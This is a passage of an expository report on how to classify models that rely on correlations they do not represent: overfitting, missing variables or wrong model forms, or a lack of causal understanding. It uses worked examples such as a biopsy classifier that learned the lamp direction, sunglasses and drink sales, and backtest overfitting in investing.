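# Overfitting, missing variables or causal misunderstanding: how to classify models that fit correlations they do not represent

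## The dispute and the terms it uses

A statistical model is a rule with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns some quantities (such as symptoms, pixels or prices) into a guess about another. Fitting the model means choosing parameters that bring the guesses close to the recorded answers. Fitting does not require the model to represent what produced the data, so a model can predict well from an association without representing its source. This report calls such an association an unmodelled correlation. When the association stops holding, the predictions that rely on it fail. Statisticians, epidemiologists and machine-learning researchers all know this failure but explain it differently. Some call it overfitting, some blame a missing variable or a wrong model form, and some say the model lacks causal understanding. The choice of explanation matters because each one leads to a different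 repair.

The disagreement appears in a short exchange on the forum LessWrong. Jacob Steinhardt (2018), in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, argued that a model that predicts well can still mislead people who use it for more than prediction. Parameters that work in familiar settings may work badly in very different ones. A good predictor also need not be a cause. For example, margarine consumption tracks the divorce rate, but that is no reason to think it causes divorce. Steinhardt called both problems "different from the typical statistical problem of overfitting". He said overfitting happens when there is too little data for the model's complexity, so that noise drives the estimate, whereas his two problems can remain however much data there is. He attributed them to mis-specification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters matches the true distribution of the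 data.

Around 2020 Rafael Harth replied in a comment that the margarine example shows only "basic overfitting". With enough statistics to compare, some pairs will match by coincidence, and a model that picks up such a match has overfitted. Harth asked why, if Steinhardt wanted to make a point about causation, the example was a correlation that nobody expects to continue. Harth also argued that the worry about very different settings is no reason to stop choosing parameters by predictive accuracy, because no choice of parameters could solve that problem. Solving it would require a better form of model or better-chosen data.

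Harth seems to be right about the margarine. The chart comes from Tyler Vigen's website *spurious correlations*, which finds its pairs by comparing every variable in a large database with every other. But Harth takes "a lot of data" to mean many variables, which make coincidences easier to find, while Steinhardt means many observations of the same variables, which make coincidences rarer. So Steinhardt picked a poor example, but his claim doesn't depend on it, and a better example is easy to find.

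### Samples, tests and interventions

In lecture notes for a data-mining course at Carnegie Mellon University, the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes a classifier from a student project in his department that sorted microscope images of biopsies into healthy and diseased. It did extremely well, but not on genuinely new images. The classifier had learned to detect the direction of the light, because the pathologists had photographed the two kinds of tissue in separate batches, with the light coming from the left for every healthy sample and from the right for every diseased one.

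The images used for fitting are the *training sample*. They are drawn from a *distribution*, which gives the probability that this source (these pathologists, these microscopes, this division into batches) produces each kind of image with each label. A *loss* is a numerical measure of how wrong the predictions are, such as the share of images that the classifier puts in the wrong class. One can average it over the training sample or, in principle, over the whole distribution.

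A flexible model can come close to memorising its training sample, so a low training loss proves little. The usual precaution is a *held-out test*, which scores the model on data kept out of the fitting. Cross-validation repeats this test, holding out a different part of the data each time. The biopsy classifier inevitably passed cross-validation, because the held-out images came from the same batches under the same lamps. Shalizi warns that cross-validation within one data set cannot detect a change in the relationship between features and outcome. Detecting such a change requires comparing different data sets.

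The other standard precaution is *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the fitted model small or simple, even if it then fits the sample less closely. This makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample, but it is much less clear that it would have helped with the biopsies. The direction of the light is a simple and very strong signal, so a penalty on complexity could well favour it over the texture of diseased tissue.

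An *intervention*, written do(x), sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. In the students' data, the probability of disease given that the light comes from the right, P(disease | light from right), is one. If somebody moves the lamp to the right, the probability of disease, P(disease | do(light from right)), stays at the ordinary rate. A model fitted to the original images has information only about the first probability.

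### Where correlations come from

The epidemiologist Maria Glymour's teaching slides, *Introduction to Using Directed Acyclic Graphs*, give a standard list of reasons why two variables X and Y may be associated. The association may arise through random fluctuation, because X causes Y, because Y causes X, because they share a common cause, or because someone has conditioned on a common effect of both. Conditioning here means looking only at cases with a certain value of the common effect, as happens when a study can enrol only survivors. A common cause that makes two variables correlate is a *confounder*, and a common effect is a *collider*.

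| Source of the correlation | Everyday example | Does it persist in fresh data from the same source? | Does it survive an intervention on X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The age of Miss America (X) tracks murders by steam and hot objects (Y) for eleven years | No | No |
| X causes Y | Homes that run the heating longer (X) have higher gas bills (Y) | Yes | Yes |
| Y causes X | People who take more painkillers (X) report more headaches (Y) | Yes | No |
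| Common cause | One sibling's eye colour (X) predicts the other's (Y) | Yes | No: coloured lenses on one sibling leave the other's eyes as they were |
| Selection on a common effect | Among restaurants that stay in business, those in the best locations (X) serve worse food (Y), because places with neither advantage close | Yes, while the same selection operates | No |

The Miss America chart is also Vigen's. The programmer David MacIver discusses it in *Correlation does not imply correlation* (2014), where he expects the match to disappear as soon as more years are added. The sibling example comes from Ilya Shpitser, who commented on Steinhardt's post to correct the idea that a robust correlation is a causal one. Siblings' eye colours are robustly correlated, but neither sibling's eyes affect the other's. The example also shows that an unmodelled correlation need not be fragile. Someone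 who knows nothing about genetics can predict one sibling's eye colour from the other's, and will keep doing well as long as families stay as they are.

Glymour remarks that the goal of an analysis is usually to eliminate four of the five explanations. That is an epidemiologist's goal. A forecaster who will only ever see more data from the same source needs to eliminate only chance and can accept any of the others. Much of the disagreement about labels comes from this difference in goals.

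The machine learning literature uses one word, "spurious", for nearly all of these cases, which makes them harder to tell apart. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) traces spurious correlations to selection bias, in which it includes limited data, imbalanced groups and sampling noise. It therefore gives the same name to a fluke and to a stable by-product of how someone collected the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) draws a finer distinction, between "world-induced" and "sampling-induced" correlations. But there "sampling-induced" refers to distortions in how data are collected, such as selection bias, and the definitions exclude chance variation in the sample by assumption. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a study of how researchers use the term, observes that they typically call a correlation spurious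 if it holds in the training set, and perhaps in the test set, but fails on data from a different distribution. The correlation in the margarine chart would already fail on the next few years of the same statistics.

### Two gaps

A small piece of arithmetic keeps these cases apart. Let S be the training sample, D the distribution it came from, and D′ the distribution where somebody will use the model. Write L for the average loss of the fitted model on each. Then

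L(D′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)]

or in words: loss in use minus training loss equals the *sampling gap* plus the *shift gap*. The identity holds for any model and any pair of distributions, since all it does is add L(D) and take it away again.

The sampling gap measures how much lower a model's error is on its training sample than on fresh data from the same source. Overfitting in the narrow sense refers only to this gap, which arises because the model has fitted accidents of a finite sample. A held-out test exposes the problem because it estimates L(D), the expected error on fresh data from that source. The shift gap measures how much the model's error rises when the source changes. A held-out test from the old source gives no information about this second gap.

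A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much a model's accuracy can fall when a correlation in its training data reverses. The model predicts a yes-or-no label from two features, a shape that determines the label and a colour that only agrees with it at a rate the experimenters choose. The test data reverse this, so that the colour disagrees with the label at the same rate. As agreement in training rises to 98 per cent, an ordinarily trained model's accuracy rises towards 99 per cent on the training data and falls to 14 per cent on the reversed data. A model that uses only shape scores about 85 per cent on both.

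Almost all of that collapse is shift gap rather than sampling gap. A rule that follows colour alone would be right on 98 per cent of fresh cases from the training source, so a model that relies on colour loses almost no accuracy there. It beats the shape model by more than ten points as long as the source does not change. The experimenters chose to reverse the colour, and the simulation does not show how often such drastic changes happen outside it.

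*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) applies the same accounting to real data. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They split the fall into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and ordinary sampling error. The adaptivity gap arises when researchers tune their models for years against the same test images, and the distribution gap corresponds to the shift gap. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error is about one point either way, far too little to explain the fall. Adaptivity should have hurt the later models most, since they had the most tuning behind them, but they lost less accuracy than the earlier ones. By elimination, that leaves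 the distribution gap, and Recht and colleagues suggest that their new images were slightly harder than the old ones. They concede that for any single model it is unclear how to tell adaptivity from shift. Still, there seems to be a shift gap of around ten points, despite the effort to reproduce the original test sets.

They use "generalization gap" only for the part that comes from random sampling. In the 2026 simulation, the term covers the whole difference between training accuracy and accuracy on the reversed data. Two researchers could therefore agree on every number in an experiment and still disagree about whether the model had a large generalization gap.

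More data from the same source reliably shrinks only the sampling gap. If the pathologists had supplied a million images instead of a few hundred, the classifier's training loss would almost equal its loss on fresh images from the same batches. The light would still fall from the right on every diseased sample, and the extra images would make the classifier seem more trustworthy. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formally describes a model as potentially vulnerable when its input splits into two parts, one whose distribution given the label is the same in training and in use, and one whose distribution given the label changes. Here the tissue is the first part and the lighting is the second, and we cannot learn from any amount of data from D what the lighting will be under D′.

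An exception arises when only the mix of inputs changes and the relation between inputs and outcome stays fixed. Shalizi calls this covariate shift in his notes, and adds that it does no harm if the estimate of the relation is very accurate. More data therefore helps in the new setting too, provided that the model family contains the true relation and the training data cover the cases where the model will be used. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, Adhyyan Narang made the related point that even a perfectly well-specified model can fail on altered inputs just because it was trained on too little data. Narang would therefore blame the data in every case, for being either too scarce or not rich enough.

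### Three labels

No one in this exchange denies that both gaps exist. The participants disagree about what to call the shift gap and what causes it.

People who call the problem *overfitting* think the model has fitted something peculiar to its training data, whether an accident of the sample or a quirk of the laboratory. Those who call it a *missing variable or wrong model form* think the model could not represent what generated the association, so the fit attributed the association to the terms the model did have. Those who call it a *lack of causal understanding* think the model captures which things occur together, when its users needed to know what would happen if something changed.

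If a model is overfitting in the narrow sense, more data must help. People who extend the term to the biopsies have to say that the data should come from other laboratories, which is a different remedy from a larger sample. The other two camps don't expect more data of the same kind to help.

On the missing-variable view, adding a variable should help, and often it does. In the biopsy example, though, a column recording the side of the lamp would be useless on its own, because lamp and disease never vary separately in the students' data and no fitting procedure could separate their contributions. Adding a variable can even make a model worse. Glymour stresses in the slides that adjusting for a common effect of two variables creates an association between them, so one has to know something about causes before deciding what to add. Calling a model mis-specified doesn't narrow down the problem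 much either. Shalizi remarks in his notebook *Misspecification in Statistical Models* that there are very few situations where anyone should think a model well-specified, and plenty of mis-specified models work.

An experiment is not always needed, even on causal grounds. The causal camp is the most inclined to call for one, and moving the lamp would certainly have settled the matter. But Glymour gives her students pairs of causal diagrams over the same five variables and asks whether perfect measurements, with no intervention, could tell them apart. In some pairs they can, because the diagrams imply different patterns of independence. Steinhardt, whose diagnosis was mis-specification, proposed a test that falls between the camps' positions. It judges parameters by whether they predict well across a wide variety of situations, including interventions when the question is causal.

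## The case for calling it overfitting

A short calculation supports Harth's view of the margarine chart. It compares ten yearly figures for the divorce rate with 1,000 unrelated series of ten figures, and assumes for the moment that every figure is an independent draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve). For two unrelated series of ten points, the probability density of the correlation r is proportional to (1 − r²)³. The area under that curve is about 0.0025 from 0.8 to 1 and about 0.457 from 0 to 1. Dividing the first area by the second gives the probability that r is above 0.8 or below −0.8, which is 0.0055. So about five or six of the 1,000 series will correlate this strongly with the divorce rate.

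Searching makes such a match likely. Someone who had picked margarine in advance would have had about one chance in 180 of seeing it, but someone who looks through all 1,000 series has a 99.6 per cent chance of finding at least one. An all-against-all search like Vigen's covers 499,500 pairs among 1,000 series, and about 2,700 of those would pass 0.8 by chance. The data scientist John Mount, quoted in Curated SQL's *The Nature of Overfitting* (2021), points out that choosing a model because it looks good on some data biases its evaluation on the same data, even if the fitting method was unbiased. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, explains that the standard theorems about averages do not hold when a model is evaluated on its own training data. Those theorems require a model that was fixed before anyone saw the cases, and a fitted model depends on those cases.

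New data will usually expose a chance match. On ten new points, each of the five or six matching series again has a probability of 0.0055 of passing 0.8, so the expected number that pass again is about 0.03. One can get the same protection without waiting for new data by searching one part of the record and testing the best match on the rest. Longer series also help, because with twenty independent points instead of ten, the expected number of chance matches among 1,000 series falls from five or six to 0.02.

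Regularisation shrinks estimates that rest on few cases. The textbook section *Overfitting* uses the example of a website that lists its best restaurants based on visitors' ratings of one to five stars. If the website ranked them by average rating, a restaurant with a single five-star rating would place above one with 300 ratings and an average of 4.7. Adding ten imaginary three-star ratings to every restaurant fixes this, because the first restaurant's average drops to 3.2 while the other's stays above 4.6.

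In real yearly data, however, each value is usually close to the previous year's, which makes strong chance correlations far more common than they are between series of independent points. Two unrelated series of ten independent points would correlate beyond 0.99 about once in 23 million comparisons. Yet the Economics Committee Newsletter lists a correlation of 0.99 between the number of lawyers in North Carolina and one category of suicides, and one of 0.94 between the number of honey-producing bee colonies and the marriage rate in Vermont.

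*Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926), a presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society, discusses such matches. One example is a pair of smooth waves with the same period, a quarter of a period apart. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. But a short stretch of a wave is nearly a straight line, and any two sloping straight lines have a correlation of exactly +1 or −1, so the two waves are strongly correlated over most short stretches.

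The same thing happens without any regular wave. In a random walk, each value equals the last one plus a random step. R-bloggers' *Spurious correlations and random walks* simulates three unrelated random walks and finds correlations of −0.49, −0.29 and 0.59. A longer record may not help, because for some processes whose behaviour changes over time, the correlation does not seem to settle even when the series are independent, a simulation result that Johansen (2007) credits to Yule in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*. Comparing year-on-year changes instead of levels does help for random walks, because the steps are independent and the original calculation applies to them.

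This complicates Steinhardt's description of overfitting as a shortage of data. A thousand years of a random walk provide many data points but only one walk, and another run of the same process could drift in the opposite direction.

### One hospital is one draw

The broad case for the overfitting label applies this reasoning to *environments*, the settings in which data arise, such as a hospital, a market or a year. A million images from one hospital are a large sample of images but a sample of only one hospital. A model that relies on that hospital's own lamps, machines and habits has fitted chance features of the sample.

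Suppose someone wants to estimate an average over all hospitals, such as the brightness of a typical image of diseased tissue, from k hospitals with n images each. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its typical error, is

(between-environment variance)/k + (within-environment variance)/(kn).

Suppose image brightness has a variance of 4 between hospitals (the between-environment variance) and 100 among images from the same hospital (the within-environment variance).

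| Hospitals (k) | Images per hospital (n) | Total images | Variance of the estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4 + 0.0001 = 4.0001 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.04 + 0.0001 = 0.0401 | 0.20 |

Collecting a million images from a single hospital instead of a hundred barely improves the estimate, because the between-environment term does not contain n. Spreading 10,000 images over a hundred hospitals cuts the error to about a tenth.

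Shalizi's biopsy classifier is an extreme case. In a hypothetical group of a hundred laboratories, each one photographs its diseased samples in one batch and its healthy samples in another, with the lamp on whichever side it happens to be. A laboratory scores +1 if the light falls from the right on the diseased tissue and −1 if it falls from the left. If both sides are equally common, the average score will typically be within 0.1 or 0.2 of zero, and the lamp's position will do little to improve the fit of a model trained on the pooled images.

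The broad case therefore moves the boundary between the two gaps by changing the definition of D. A failure at another laboratory is a shift gap if D is "images from this laboratory", but a sampling gap if D is "images from laboratories like this one", because the training data then contain only one laboratory from D. The arithmetic works with either definition. The margarine calculation also applies to ten hospitals with different disease rates and 1,000 recorded characteristics unrelated to disease. On the same assumptions as before, about five or six of the characteristics will correlate with the disease rate beyond 0.8, however many patients each hospital contributes. This parallel is probably the best argument for using one word for both problems.

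The matching remedy is to hold out whole environments. If images from every hospital are in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by identifying each hospital from its scanner and using patterns specific to that hospital. Fitting the model on ninety hospitals and testing it on ten others prevents this. With only a few hospitals, developers can leave out one at a time and average the scores, though the average will be rough. With data from only one hospital, no technique can estimate how much hospitals differ.

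With a hundred hospitals we know the average brightness to within about 0.2, but the next hospital will still differ from that average by about 2, because adding hospitals does not make them more alike. If a model needs the right value for each hospital, it also needs some data from that hospital.

### What the word covers

Whether reliance on one hospital's lamps counts as overfitting depends on the definition, and people define the word differently. *What is overfitting?* (2021), an abstract from the High Performance Computing Center in Stuttgart (HLRS), separates two concepts. The first, which may be called the gap definition, is that a model overfits if its training error is very different from its test error, or from the lowest error that any model could achieve. The second, the complexity definition, is that a model overfits if a simpler one would generalise better in the same context.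 Neither is precise, because the modeller has to decide how big a gap is acceptable, and the abstract says the measure of simplicity is usually "in the eye of the beholder". A page from IEEE lists several measures of a model's capacity, including the number of free parameters, and notes that each yields a different bound on the error.

The difference between the definitions matters in ordinary work. The blog post *Revisiting the bias variance tradeoff* describes a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, which did much better on its training data than on its test data. It still beat models with no such gap, including logistic regression, a much simpler method. The blogger's colleagues disagreed about whether the gap was bad. The forest overfitted by the gap definition but not by the complexity definition, because the simpler models they tried did worse.

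Other writers use the word more loosely. Langford (2015), in *11 Clever Methods of Overfitting and how to avoid them*, reposts a list from 2005 that includes bad statistics, brittle measures of performance and "human-loop" overfitting, in which the person adjusting the model is part of the fitting process. The textbook section *Overfitting* defines it as relying on regularities that appear in the training examples but not in the test examples or "in the world from which the data is taken". By that definition, the biopsy classifier overfit if the world is all laboratories, but not if it is one laboratory, where the lamp is a real regularity. People who hold the broad view are therefore using an existing meaning, but they have to say which world they have in mind.

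The difference between the two definitions is clearest in *benign overfitting*, where a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well. *Benign overfitting in linear regression*, by Bartlett and colleagues, explains the simplest setting, a linear model with more adjustable weights than data points. Many choices of weights then reproduce every training answer, noise included, and the fitting procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

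Suppose, for example, that one strong feature carries the signal and a very large number d of weak features carry none. The strong feature picks up the pattern that the n training cases share. The procedure fits the remaining noise in each case by spreading tiny weights over the weak features. There are so many of these features that their values in any two cases are nearly unrelated, so weights that fit the noise in one case have almost no effect on another. On a new case, these weights add an error whose variance is roughly n/d times the noise variance. For 100 cases and a million weak features, that is one ten-thousandth of the noise variance. The weak features must also be weak enough in total that the procedure does not use them to fit the signal in place of the strong feature.

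Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro study a noisy linear model where this smallest-weights solution is consistent, meaning that its error approaches the best possible as the data grow. They show that a standard method of proof, which bounds the gap between training error and true error for a whole set of models at once, cannot explain this consistency, but that a bound covering only models with zero training error can.

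Under the complexity definition this looks like a paradox, because a million useless features ought to do harm. HLRS argues that it is puzzling only to people who expect simpler models to generalise better. Under the gap definition, the answer depends on which gap is measured. A model with zero training error still has a gap between training and test error, because nobody can predict the noise in new cases, but its test error is close to the lowest achievable.

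It is less clear how much these surprises matter in practice. *Position: Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* asserts that there is little evidence that many prominent ones appear in real applications. Its examples include double descent, in which test error rises as a model grows and then falls again. In any case, benign overfitting gives no reassurance about the biopsies. It requires many weak, useless features and new cases from the same source as the training data, but the lamp is one strong feature and the new images came from a different source.

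The HLRS abstract also discusses why overfitting should count against a model. One traditional answer is that a model adjusted to fit known data is worse supported than one that predicted them independently. Citing the philosopher Colin Howson, the abstract argues that this is wrong in general, and that the adjustment matters only when the two models otherwise have equal support. This seems to explain why the margarine chart is such an easy case, since its correlation has nothing else in its favour. If a search had turned up a relation that physicists already had good reason to expect, few people would dismiss it because of the search.

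Ben Recht, who led the study that rebuilt ImageNet's test set, thinks textbooks are wrong about overfitting. They commonly divide a model's expected squared error into noise, bias (how far off its predictions are on average over many possible training samples) and variance (how much its predictions change from one sample to the next). They then teach that complex models have low bias and high variance, so the best model has intermediate complexity. In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, Recht (2025) accepts the division, which is an identity, but denies the trade-off. Nothing in the mathematics makes bias or variance rise when the other falls, and both could be zero. He calls it "terrible advice" to teach that a model that fits its training data perfectly won't generalise, that a good test error requires regularisation, or that one should not use a held-out set too many times. His own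 procedure is to collect as much data as possible, split it, find many models that fit the training part exactly, and keep the one with the lowest test error. He admits that there is "a lot of magic" in finding those models.

In a discussion of *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* on the forum Tildes, one reader objected that with enough attempts the last step fits the test set. Another argued that complexity can be measured, for instance with the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty of two for each parameter. Recht's position is stronger on that point, because counting parameters works badly for benign overfitting, where a million extra parameters do no harm. On repeated testing, Recht and the first reader both seem to be right, but for different amounts of data. The strongest of 1,000 chance correlations is typically about 0.88 with ten independent points and about 0.03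 with 10,000. Recht has large benchmarks in mind, where studies of test-set reuse have found little harm, and his advice is unsuitable for a dataset of ten yearly figures.

### Where the broad case stops working

Recht does not treat a model's failure at a new hospital as overfitting. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, he says that benchmarks have very robust internal validity, which here means that it is hard to overfit a test set by reusing it, but he thinks their scores do not predict how a model will do on new data. He mentions radiology models that fail when someone changes the X-ray machine and sepsis models that fail at a different hospital. The only remedy he offers is to keep updating the models and hope for the best.

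The broad case is more hopeful, provided that future environments come from the same population as past ones. Suppose a health service picks a hundred of its hospitals at random, fits a model on data from ninety and tests it on the other ten. The result is a fair estimate of how well the model will do, on average, in the service's remaining hospitals, as long as those hospitals do not change. This is a better test than a random split of images from one hospital.

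No amount of past data can establish the assumption. *Generalization (or Overfitting)* (Formánek, 2025) presents generalisation as a version of David Hume's problem of induction, that experience of some cases gives no logical guarantee about others. Any mathematical proof that a model will generalise has to assume something first. In *Benchmarking Culture*, a summary of a conference talk, Recht also cites Hume and says that researchers convince themselves through evaluation because formal proof is impossible. If all hundred hospitals use the same type of scanner and then replace it next year, data from the ten held-out hospitals contain no information about the replacement. Even a tiny between-environment variance estimated from the old scanners would be useless for predicting how the model will perform on the new ones.

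Interventions are a harder problem for the broad case, because an association can be stable across environments and still fail when someone intervenes. If painkillers go with headaches in all hundred hospitals, a model that predicts headaches from painkillers will pass when tested on any held-out hospital, but withdrawing the painkillers won't prevent the headaches. The model hasn't fitted an accident of the patients or the hospitals, so it is hard to see what calling this "overfitting" would add. The exception is a sample in which some hospitals have already withdrawn the painkillers for reasons unrelated to the headaches, since their records would show whether headaches continue after withdrawal.

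Even where the broad case holds, the usual remedies for overfitting have to be adapted. More data has to mean images from more hospitals, and a team told only to "get more data" may well spend its budget on more images from the hospital it already has. Regularisation is the hardest remedy to adapt. Confounding provably resembles overfitting in a special class of linear models, so ordinary penalties are of some use there, but in general they are not guaranteed to remove a signal like the lamp. A closer equivalent would penalise features whose relation to the label varies between laboratories. Computing that penalty requires a record of which laboratory each image came from, so the developers would first have to add that variable to their data.

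## The case for calling it a missing variable or a wrong model form

Recording which laboratory each image came from is a step towards a different diagnosis. The model may fail because it lacks a variable, or because it has every variable it needs but relates them in the wrong way. A wrong form is easier to isolate because it can cause failure without noise, a hidden variable or a search through thousands of candidates.

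### A straight line through a curve

Suppose that y is exactly x², and someone who does not know this fits a straight line. If the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the line with the smallest squared error is y = x − 1/6, which accounts for 94 per cent of the variance in y. If they are spread evenly from 2 to 3, the best line has slope 5 instead of 1. The first line, used on inputs from 2 to 3, predicts about 2.3 at x = 2.5, where the right answer is 6.25. Its average squared error rises from 0.006 to 17.3.

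Steinhardt used a graph of this kind to separate mis-specification from overfitting. Any large sample from 0 to 1 gives almost the same line, so the sampling gap is close to zero and the shift gap accounts for nearly the whole increase. There is no causal mistake either, because x does determine y, and the line is as wrong for someone who sets x to 2.5 as for someone who only observes it.

Fitting the line to a wider range of inputs helps but does not solve the problem. The best line for inputs from 0 to 3 has slope 3. It cuts the error on inputs from 2 to 3 from 17.3 to 0.45, but raises the error on inputs from 0 to 1 from 0.006 to 0.45. More data will not remove the remaining error, but adding an x² term to the model will. Any three exact points between 0 and 1 are then enough to determine the whole curve.

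In a comment on Steinhardt's post, Roger Dearnaley argued that a capable learning system would not keep fitting a line. It would try other kinds of curve and soon find that a quadratic fits best. That is right for exact data, but noisy data requires many more observations. Between 0 and 1, the curve is never more than 1/6 from the best line. If y also contains noise of variance 1, it takes about 720 observations to estimate the coefficient on x², whose true value is 1, with a typical error of 0.5. The prediction at x = 2.5 will still typically be off by about 2. The quadratic is an improvement because it replaces an error that more data cannot shrink with one that more data can, but in a small sample the new error may be larger.

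Searching through model forms also cannot establish how a relation behaves outside the range of the data, however large the sample. Data from 0 to 1 cannot rule out a relation that follows x² up to 1 and then levels off. A user who extrapolates beyond 1 needs a reason from outside the data to believe that the same form continues.

A wrong model form doesn't always matter, either. Another commenter, Chantiel, pointed out that someone who knows only Newton's physics can usefully set gravity at the Earth's surface to 9.8 metres per second squared, because that value works best in their model.

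### Drinks and sunglasses

Steinhardt gave an example of a missing variable in which consumers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data set does not record the temperature. Any recorded variable that tracks temperature will seem to predict the preference. Steinhardt was interested in inferring preferences from choices, but sales figures are enough to show the mechanism.

Let T be the day's temperature, Y a shop's sales of cold drinks and X its sales of sunglasses, each measured as a deviation from its average. T has variance 1, and

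Y = T + e and X = T + u,

where e and u are independent noises of variance 1. Sunglasses have no effect on drinks. X and Y each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1, because T is all they have in common. The slope of the best line for predicting Y from X is the covariance divided by the variance of X, or 1/2 = 0.5. The squared error is 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Someone who predicted average drink sales every day would have an error of 2.0, so the sunglasses are useful.

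Now suppose that sunglasses sales come to depend on fashion instead of the weather, but vary as much as before. X no longer carries any information about Y, and the old rule's error is 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5. The shop would do better to predict the average, which has an error of 2.

If the shop had recorded the temperature, a regression on both variables would have given T a coefficient of 1 and X a coefficient of 0. Its error would have been 1.0 both before and after the change. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the shop's thermometer readings contain noise of variance 1.

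| What the model uses | Slope on X | Error in training | Error once X stops tracking T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always predicts the average) | none | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sunglasses sales | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Sunglasses sales and a poor thermometer | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| Sunglasses sales and the true temperature | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the poor thermometer, two thirds of the false slope remains, because sunglasses sales still provide information about the temperature that the thermometer missed. Recording the right variable badly therefore only partly fixes the model, although here it is enough for the model to keep predicting better than the plain average after the change.

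The general rule is the *omitted-variable formula*. Suppose that Y = βX + γZ + noise, where the noise is unrelated to X and Z. If the model leaves out Z, then with enough data its slope on X settles at

β + γ · Cov(X, Z)/Var(X).

In the shop, β is 0, γ is 1 and the ratio is 1/2. The formula shows that a missing variable distorts the slope only if it contributes to Y and correlates with X. An unrecorded influence on drink sales that was uncorrelated with sunglasses would only add noise.

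The formula also shows which part of a fitted slope is likely to change in data from another source. β is the contribution of X itself, while the other term depends on how X and Z move together in this particular source. If β is 0.3, γ is 1 and the ratio changes from 0.5 to −0.5, the slope goes from 0.8 to −0.2, although X and Z each affect Y exactly as before. Someone who says that the model overfitted its environment can report this change, but the greatest advantage of the missing-variable view is probably that someone who knows about Z can monitor how it moves with X.

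Finding out that something is missing is harder. The standard check is to plot the *residuals*, the differences between the actual and predicted values, and look for a pattern. For the line fitted to x², the plot shows a clear one, with positive residuals at both ends of the range and negative residuals in the middle. But plotting the shop's residuals against sunglasses sales shows no pattern if all the quantities follow normal distributions, because the two are then independent. The residuals do correlate with temperature, at about 0.41, and a plot against the calendar would probably show that the model predicts too few drink sales in summer. However, the shop needs the missing variable or a stand-in for it to make either plot.

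The label "mis-specified" also doesn't fit both examples equally well. The line fitted to x² is mis-specified in Steinhardt's sense, because no straight line matches the true relation. The shop's model is not mis-specified in that sense if the distributions are normal, because drink sales given sunglasses sales then have a mean of 0.5X and a variance of 1.5, which a linear model can match exactly. The model leaves out only the reason the data have this pattern. It counts as mis-specified only when compared with the process that produced the data, and that comparison brings this diagnosis close to the causal one.

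### When adding a variable creates the error

Glymour raises the main objection to the missing-variable view, which is that adjusting for common effects can produce a false effect. A small example shows how large that false effect can be.

Let X be the quality of a restaurant's location and Y the quality of its food. Suppose that they are independent and that each has variance 1. The restaurant's takings depend on both, so that C = X + Y + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. A regression of Y on X alone gives a slope of 0 and explains none of the variance, which is correct. Now add C. Subtracting X from C leaves Y plus noise of variance 1, and the best guess for Y is half of that difference:

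predicted Y = 0.5C − 0.5X.

The share of variance explained has risen from 0 to 0.5, and the coefficient on X has gone from 0 to −0.5.

This is a sound prediction. Of two restaurants with equal takings, the one in the worse location probably serves the better food, and the rule will work just as well for other restaurants in the same town. But someone who read the coefficient of −0.5 on location as a causal effect would conclude that moving to a better street makes the food worse. The rule is also useless to anyone who has to judge the food before the takings are known. If they put in average takings and keep the coefficient on location, their squared error is 1.25, compared with 1.0 for always predicting average food.

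In the shop, adding temperature raised the share of variance explained from 0.25 to 0.5 and removed a false slope. In the restaurants, adding takings raised the share from 0 to 0.5 but created a false slope. Both additions would also improve predictions on held-out data from the same source. They differ in that the weather comes before the sales, while the takings come after the cooking.

Takings would normally count as a relevant variable, because they correlate with the outcome and improve the prediction. Defenders of the missing-variable view therefore can't exclude them just by saying that they meant only relevant variables. They also need to know that takings are an effect of the food. Causal knowledge is also needed when a variable lies on the path between cause and outcome. If advertising raises sales by bringing in customers, a model that adjusts for the number of customers will hide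 that effect.

### The dispute over investment factors

Professional investors are having this argument about *factor investing*, which means buying shares with some measurable characteristic that is supposed to earn higher returns. Two well-known examples are "value", a low price relative to the company's book value, and "momentum", a recent run of rising prices. Researchers have published hundreds of factors, and many have disappointed investors. The common explanation is *backtest overfitting*. A backtest simulates how a strategy would have done in the past. A researcher who runs thousands of backtests and reports the best one has repeated the search that produced the margarine chart.

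In *Causal Factor Investing* (2023), Marcos López de Prado accepts that this happens but argues that it is only half of the problem. He divides spurious findings into two types. A type-A finding mistakes noise for signal. For a given number of attempts, it becomes less likely as the sample grows, and corrections for multiple testing can address it. A type-B finding mistakes a real association for a causal one, usually because the model is mis-specified. It can arise from a single test, and corrections for multiple testing do not address it. It also becomes more likely as the sample grows, because the researcher can measure the misleading association more precisely.

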